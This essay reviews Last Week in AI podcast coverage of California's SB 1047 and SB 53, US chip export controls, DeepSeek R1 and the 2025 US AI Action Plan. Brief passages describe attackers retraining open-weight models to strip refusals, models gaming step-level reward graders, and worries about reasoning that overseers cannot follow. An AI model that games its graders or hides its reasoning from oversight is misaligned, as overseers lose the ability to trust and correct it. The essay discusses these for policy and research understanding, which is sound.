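The hosts spent another ten minutes on the amendments in #180. Last Week in AI (2024) listed the story under a headline about California weakening the bill "before final vote", but the episode came out on 2 September, after the legislature's final votes at the end of August. On #181, they spent five minutes on a poll in which seven in ten Californians supported the bill and said they would blame Governor Gavin Newsom for an AI catastrophe if he vetoed it. The second finding is weak evidence, since people asked to imagine a catastrophe will usually blame somebody. The hosts spent two and a half minutes on Elon Musk's support, which was more telling than the poll because his own company,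 xAI, would have had to comply with the bill.

### Would Newsom sign?

When Kurenkov and Harris recorded #182, *Alexa 2.0, MiniMax, Surskever raises $1B, SB 1047 approved*, SB 1047 awaited only Governor Newsom's decision. Kurenkov thought Newsom was more likely than not to sign it, since both he and the bill's sponsors were Democrats. Harris looked up the odds on the betting site Polymarket and found a 38% chance that Newsom would sign. He pointed to heavy lobbying by big technology companies and Y Combinator. He also said that people on all sides were exaggerating, and that some claimed the bill did things it didn't do.

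Kurenkov then revised his view on air. He said Newsom had promoted AI as good for California's economy and would not want to anger the industry, so the outcome was "very much still up in the air". This was the better analysis, because party loyalty is a poor guide to what Newsom will sign. Nearly every bill the Democratic legislature sends him is a Democratic one, and he vetoes many of them.

Harris was also right that some opponents made false claims about the bill. They warned that it would send startup founders to prison, but the only route to prison had been perjury, which the August amendments removed, and the cost condition exempted nearly every startup. But many founders at a party celebrating the veto were sincerely worried about open source, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. One critic interviewed for the film wanted rules on applications instead. Another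 thought the bill too weak and wanted strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful.

The next item on #182 covered a research team's attempt to build safeguards for open-weight models that survive when someone retrains a downloaded copy. As Harris explained it, the team first trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then simulates an attacker who retrains it to comply, and adjusts the model so that the attack fails. An outer loop preserves the model's useful abilities. Harris called the method better than earlier techniques, but said it did poorly against attacks that retrain only some of the model's parameters and would probably fail against attacks that nobody had thought of yet. He said somebody would find such an attack sooner or later after a model's release. If he is right, a developer of open-weight models could take reasonable care, using the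 best method available, and still release a model that others can make dangerous.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He gave several reasons. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, in a passage that The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024) quoted. It also ignored whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. And by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", as AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* reported. (The newsletter's publisher is linked to one of the bill's co-sponsors.)

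These reasons support opposite criticisms of the bill: that it covered too little, because small models can be as dangerous as large ones, and that it covered too much, because most uses of a large model are harmless. The point about small models is stronger, especially given the $100 million condition. The point about uses doesn't address the bill's purpose, which was to prevent dangers such as a terrorist getting help with a pathogen from a general chatbot. Nobody can register that use in advance as a "high-risk deployment," so a law against it has to deal with what the model can do.

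Last Week in AI covered the veto in episode #185, *Movie Gen, ChatGPT Canvas, OpenAI's VC Round, SB 1047 Vetoed* (2024). Harris was away, and the guest host, Gavin Purcell, asked whether he had supported the bill. Kurenkov did not answer directly, but said people in AI safety generally saw it as a good step. Purcell had some sympathy for the veto because of competition with China, but thought the world needed some version of the bill.

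Kurenkov said the governor preferred to regulate how AI is used rather than model size, an approach closer to the EU's AI Act. This describes Newsom's message fairly but is only partly right about the EU. The AI Act sorts applications by risk, but it also puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's bill. Kurenkov also said he would not be surprised to see another version of the bill in the next session.

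### What became of both proposals

He was right. Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group on frontier models, and Wiener drew on its report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. On a Lawfare podcast that October, Wiener discussed what he had learned from SB 1047.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and follow what they publish. Developers also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, and whistleblowers get protection. The law drops SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and duty to hold back a dangerous model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for singling out models by size, but a year later he signed a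 law that does the same, so he probably objected most to the liability in SB 1047.

Gladstone's plan made much less progress in Washington. In 2024 and 2025, Congress did not create a licensing agency or limit the computing power used to train AI models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published that July is separate from Gladstone's similarly named plan. Gladstone's proposal to control the AI supply chain had the best prospects because the United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

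## Chip export controls, DeepSeek and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

The October 2022 rules require companies to get a US licence before they sell the fastest AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. Officials wanted to limit the computing power available to China's armed forces and to AI developers who might work for them. The podcast covered the rules from the spring of 2023, through DeepSeek's success in January 2025, to the US AI Action Plan that July. By then the Trump administration had begun to loosen the controls, although Harris wanted them tightened.

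### How the controls work

At first a chip needed an export licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Both matter because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results during training. Nvidia slowed the connections on its flagship H100, kept most of its arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800.

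In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this loophole by dropping the connection test, so fast arithmetic alone could now put a chip under the rules. Schneider (2023) discussed the revision with three chip analysts in *EMERGENCY POD*. Regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 148 × 16, or about 2,370, just under one of those lower limits.

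The H20 is more useful than its score suggests. It reads from memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers. Chinese companies also trained competitive models on H20s, as Fortune (2025) reported.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First limits on chips and chipmaking equipment; Nvidia responds with the H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits now cover the H800; Nvidia responds with the H20 |
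| January 2025 | President Biden's "diffusion rule" sets limits for most of the world; the Trump administration drops it in May |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence, and Nvidia expects a $5.5 billion charge |
| July 2025 | The administration says it will allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |

The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so in December the administration offered China a chip more than six times as fast as the one it had restricted in April.

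### Slowed, smuggled and rented chips

In May 2023 the hosts spent a little over four minutes of #122 on an article titled "China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules", according to the show's timestamps. Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023) summarized the reasoning behind the claim, which came from Reuters. Nvidia was selling slowed-down chips that complied with the rules, and even those were an improvement for Chinese firms. This was a fair description of the rules' first seven months, and the sale of these chips was the loophole that Washington closed in October 2023.

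Closing that loophole did not address chip smuggling. Last Week in AI's *#128*, released in July 2023, had segments on ByteDance buying $1 billion of Nvidia chips and on China's underground chip market. According to GZERO Media, vendors in Shenzhen claimed to be moving hundreds or even thousands of banned chips.

A year later, in Last Week in AI's *#177*, which Kurenkov hosted with Jon Krohn while Harris was away, Kurenkov described a New York Times investigation. It found that one business owner had recently shipped more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth over $100 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China, and that some vendors promised delivery within two weeks. Kurenkov thought such export controls were very difficult to enforce.

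Episode #181 of Last Week in AI, from September 2024, included a segment on Chinese engineers who rented Nvidia chips through decentralized online services, according to the podcast's listings. Renting requires no smuggling because the chips never have to enter China.

The hosts had also discussed DeepSeek's computing cluster before the company became famous. On 17 September 2024, Last Week in AI's *#182* included seven minutes on the Fire-Flyer paper, in which DeepSeek described a system of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. Kurenkov introduced the company as one that had released some powerful models, particularly for coding. Harris said its engineers had cut costs by half and energy use by 40%. He was most interested in a chart showing that chips' arithmetic was improving much faster than their memory or connections, so that a developer may own plenty of arithmetic and be unable to keep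 it busy. (He gave the growth rates as threefold, 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold a year. The usual published estimates give those increases for every two years.)

Kurenkov and Harris discussed the paper as engineering, and neither connected it with export controls. In hindsight it was a useful clue, since a company that can get more out of weak connections is well placed to use an H800. Later in the episode, discussing a Chinese phone chip, Harris said the controls would "start to kick in more and more over time" and that China was likely to fall further behind.

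### How the hosts explained R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. In *#198*, recorded on 31 January, Kurenkov and Harris (2025) moved the open-source block to the front of the show and skipped research papers to make room for it. Kurenkov had gone back to their early-January discussion of V3, the model R1 was built on, and credited Harris with calling V3 a huge deal.

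Most of their explanation concerned R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained almost entirely by trial and error:

1. DeepSeek started with V3, which had already learned from a great deal of text.
2. It told the model to write its reasoning in one marked space and its answer after it.
3. It set maths and coding problems, whose answers a computer can check.
4. It rewarded right answers, and did not show the model how a person would reason.

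As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought and got more answers right, without being told that longer reasoning would help. Harris considered this the most important result, because researchers had spent about two years on more complicated schemes. One was to train a second model to grade each reasoning step, but the first model then learns to write whatever steps get high grades. Kurenkov pointed out that DeepSeek had tried step-by-step grading and found it wasn't worth the computation.

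The hosts mentioned the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, without explaining it in detail. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Comparing the attempts with one another takes less compute than older methods, which train another large model to estimate how good each attempt is.

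R1-Zero sometimes switched languages mid-thought. To make R1 readable, DeepSeek first trained it on examples of clear reasoning and then returned to trial and error. Harris said this slightly reduced performance, and called human intelligibility a "tax". He expected competition to push companies towards reasoning that people can't follow, which would make dangerous plans harder to spot. He also thought the model mixed languages because some words convey more meaning. Kurenkov's simpler explanation was that nothing keeps the language normal if the reward depends only on the result. He cited a 2017 experiment in which two bargaining programs drifted into gibberish. His explanation is enough to account for the mixing, though Harris's worry about competition doesn't depend on which of them is right.

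Kurenkov also raised the method's main limit. It works where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for many kinds of reasoning.

### Six million dollars and a 17% fall

The press widely reported that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $6 million. That figure is for V3 and covers only the final training run. DeepSeek counted about 2.79 million chip-hours and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.6 million. The run would take 57 days on the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used, which is about as many chips as were in the single shipment from Hong Kong that Kurenkov had described in August.

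Both hosts explained that the figure left out the cost of infrastructure, and Harris added that it excluded failed experiments. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek's servers had cost $1.3 billion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later put DeepSeek's total spending at probably closer to $1 billion. Both estimates are far above the $6 million in the headline, though training a model that good for $5.6 million was still an achievement.

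Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value. Kurenkov could see some logic in this, because DeepSeek had managed without the most expensive chips, and investors were already nervous that spending on data centres might not pay off. Harris thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that companies will want more chips if each one now yields far more intelligence. He also wondered whether somebody had traded on advance knowledge of Trump's threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, but he had no evidence and said the matter was ambiguous.

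CSET noted that within about a month Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered and the big developers had not cut their plans. Microsoft's chief executive had made the same argument as Harris, citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. The recovery supports the argument, although a share price mostly reflects what investors believe.

### Had the controls failed?

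Harris argued that DeepSeek's R1 made export controls "even more critical", because if each chip can do more, withholding one does more damage. He put DeepSeek's cost advantage over OpenAI's o1 at roughly 30 times and concluded that "Compute matters 30 times more than it did yesterday." A common reaction was that R1 had instead shown the controls to be useless, since more than two years after the first rules a Chinese company had come close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and had perhaps become more efficient because chips were scarce.

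Both readings leave out the possibility that export controls preserve a lead without keeping a rival below a fixed level of ability. Suppose an American company has 100,000 chips, a Chinese one has 10,000, and both become 30 times as efficient. The American company still has a tenfold lead, as Harris would expect, but the Chinese company can now do three times as much as the American one could before. If the controls are meant to stop China from getting a model that can help with cyberattacks, for example, the American lead is of little use once China has such a model.

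CSET's analysis gives another reason to doubt that the export controls failed. DeepSeek could well have bought its H800s legally before October 2023, so V3 is better evidence about the original rules, with their loophole, than about the revised ones. The company also had access to an estimated 10,000 H100s, which would have had to be smuggled. CSET agreed with another analyst that judging the tighter controls would take time and new generations of chips.

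Harris went further on #198, saying the controls were working because DeepSeek would have done even better with more hardware. That is plausible, and he could point to complaints from DeepSeek's chief executive about access to chips. But one can say the same after any Chinese success, however large, so the argument can't be used to test whether the policy works.

He expected computing power to be decisive again over the next six to twelve months, with Western models "clearly pulling ahead" unless China concentrated its chips. He also expected open-weight models to keep narrowing the gap with closed ones. Chinese companies were already making some of the best open-weight models, so that trend would make a clear Western lead less likely.

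The evidence from 2026 favours him on chips. In episode #231, that January, a speaker paraphrased DeepSeek's founder as saying that access to chips was the only thing stopping China from beating the Americans, according to a transcript summary of Last Week in AI. According to a summary of another episode early that year, Baidu was short of chips for research because its chatbot's users took up so many. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) described an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as the most powerful in the world when it came out in June. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because American companies also had more money and the US government changed the rules repeatedly in between.

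Limits on chip sales can't prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek openly used it to train smaller models on R1's reasoning, and OpenAI said in January 2025 it had signs that DeepSeek had done the same with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the accusations are right, part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from the work of companies with more chips. But distillation mainly helps a company catch up, and somebody still has to train the stronger model first.

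### America's Superintelligence Project

A listener asked what DeepSeek meant for US regulation, and whether caution would now make America lose the AI race. Harris answered by previewing a report that Gladstone had been working on for a year. He said that people who worry about controlling superintelligence tend to be unrealistic about negotiating with China, while people who worry about China tend to ignore the control problem. He wanted a policy that addressed both concerns.

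*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Gladstone published in April 2025, argues that if the US government backs a national effort to build superintelligence, security has to come first. Otherwise China could steal the models, sabotage the data centres or exploit the project's dependence on Chinese parts. The project would also need a way to control what it built, and checks on the few people in charge.

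In episode #198, Harris said he wanted America ahead so that its labs could work on alignment without being rushed. Security supports that goal because a stolen model would wipe out the lead. Export controls can also help, by lengthening the lead without making American labs move any faster. But the lead only improves safety if the country ahead is willing to use the extra time on alignment. A government that has just paid for a superintelligence project may be reluctant to slow down, particularly if it believes China is close.

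How close China is also matters. Harris said a Chinese bank's plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI was worth $240 billion, not the $137 billion that Western media reported, because money buys more in China. That adjustment makes sense for wages and construction, but much less sense for imported chips, which are priced in dollars and which he thought China lacked.

### The Action Plan on air

The White House released the US AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Kurenkov and Harris (2025) discussed it in *#218*, recorded two days later. Harris had read the plan on a flight to New York for a Fox News interview about it, and friends of his had attended the launch.

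He had expected little on loss of control, since the administration had been playing down such risks, but he found support for research on controlling AI and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and plans to watch for trouble in the job market and in national security. He called it "a really, really impressive document" that read as if builders had written it. He also liked its attention to supply chains, the subject of Gladstone's own work.

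The plan does propose a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Harris had a different concern, that people could lose control of a superintelligence, and he acknowledged the difference when he said that loss of control was "implied". The research could help with both problems, so it was reasonable for him to welcome it, but the proposal doesn't show that the administration had adopted his view of the risk.

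One of Harris's two objections was to the renewed sale of H20s, which he understood as part of a strategy to spread American technology and deny customers to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. He granted that there was a legitimate argument for this, but would have kept export controls on the H20 for longer. The plan doesn't mention the H20. It calls for denying advanced computing power to adversaries and for exploring ways to verify where chips are, which is in tension with the sales the administration had agreed to allow earlier that month.

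Harris also completely disagreed with the plan's claim that AI will complement workers and not replace them. He said this might hold for a while, but he didn't think any frontier lab took the idea seriously. The plan qualifies this claim slightly by proposing to study AI's effects on jobs and to retrain people who lose theirs.

Kurenkov was more interested in how the plan worked. At 26 pages, it was shorter and more concrete than the AI frameworks of previous years, and it listed over 90 actions, often assigned to a named agency. He expected the government to carry out many of them. He also noted the rule that agencies should buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top down ideological bias". In practice, he said, this meant including only what the federal government thinks is true. The rule covers government contracts, so companies could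 still sell any model to other customers. But Kurenkov was right that the rule is hard to apply fairly, because some official has to decide what counts as objective. Harris replied that the Biden administration's language on diversity had been just as political, then agreed that deciding what is unbiased was "a whole can of worms".

Harris also said that China funds non-profit groups in the United States to delay data centres in court, generally without the groups knowing where the money comes from. He said Gladstone had uncovered this for its report that spring, and that he hadn't seen it documented publicly in the same way. He named no group, lawsuit or payment, so this is an unchecked allegation from a firm with a stake in the subject. Even evidence of Chinese money would not be enough to prove it, because local people have their own reasons to sue over power, water and noise.

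### What the government did next

Trump signed three orders on the day the plan came out, covering the ideological rule, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the ideological rule into contracts. A framework for national AI legislation followed in 2026, and CSIS's *Trump's National AI Framework and Super Micro's Chip Smuggling Indictment* discussed it. Kurenkov had expected action, and he was largely right on these points.

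US chip policy moved further from what Harris wanted. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government a share of their revenue from AI chip sales to China, which Last Week in AI covered in *#220*, released during Harris's long absence. This fee does nothing for security, because the chips can train the same models whether or not the government collects it.

China then made the strategy harder to carry out. It demanded that Nvidia explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, according to The Batch's *China Questions Nvidia, When Models Memorize, Mixture of Video Experts*, and later barred its big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. The Batch's *AI Agents Spend Money, Online Betting Automates, ChatGPT Users Shift* interpreted the ban as a sign that China could now do without American designs. The ban could equally have been a way to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers while their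 products were still worse. The podcast reported in early 2026 that Alibaba had received approval to import H200s, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet good or plentiful enough.

Smuggling also continued. The same CSIS discussion covered Nvidia's permission to sell H200s to China and the indictment of a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for smuggling Nvidia chips there. By June 2026 Washington had restricted foreign access to a model as well as chips, limiting who could use Claude Fable 5. A guest on Schneider's podcast complained that Canadians couldn't use the model, while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China.
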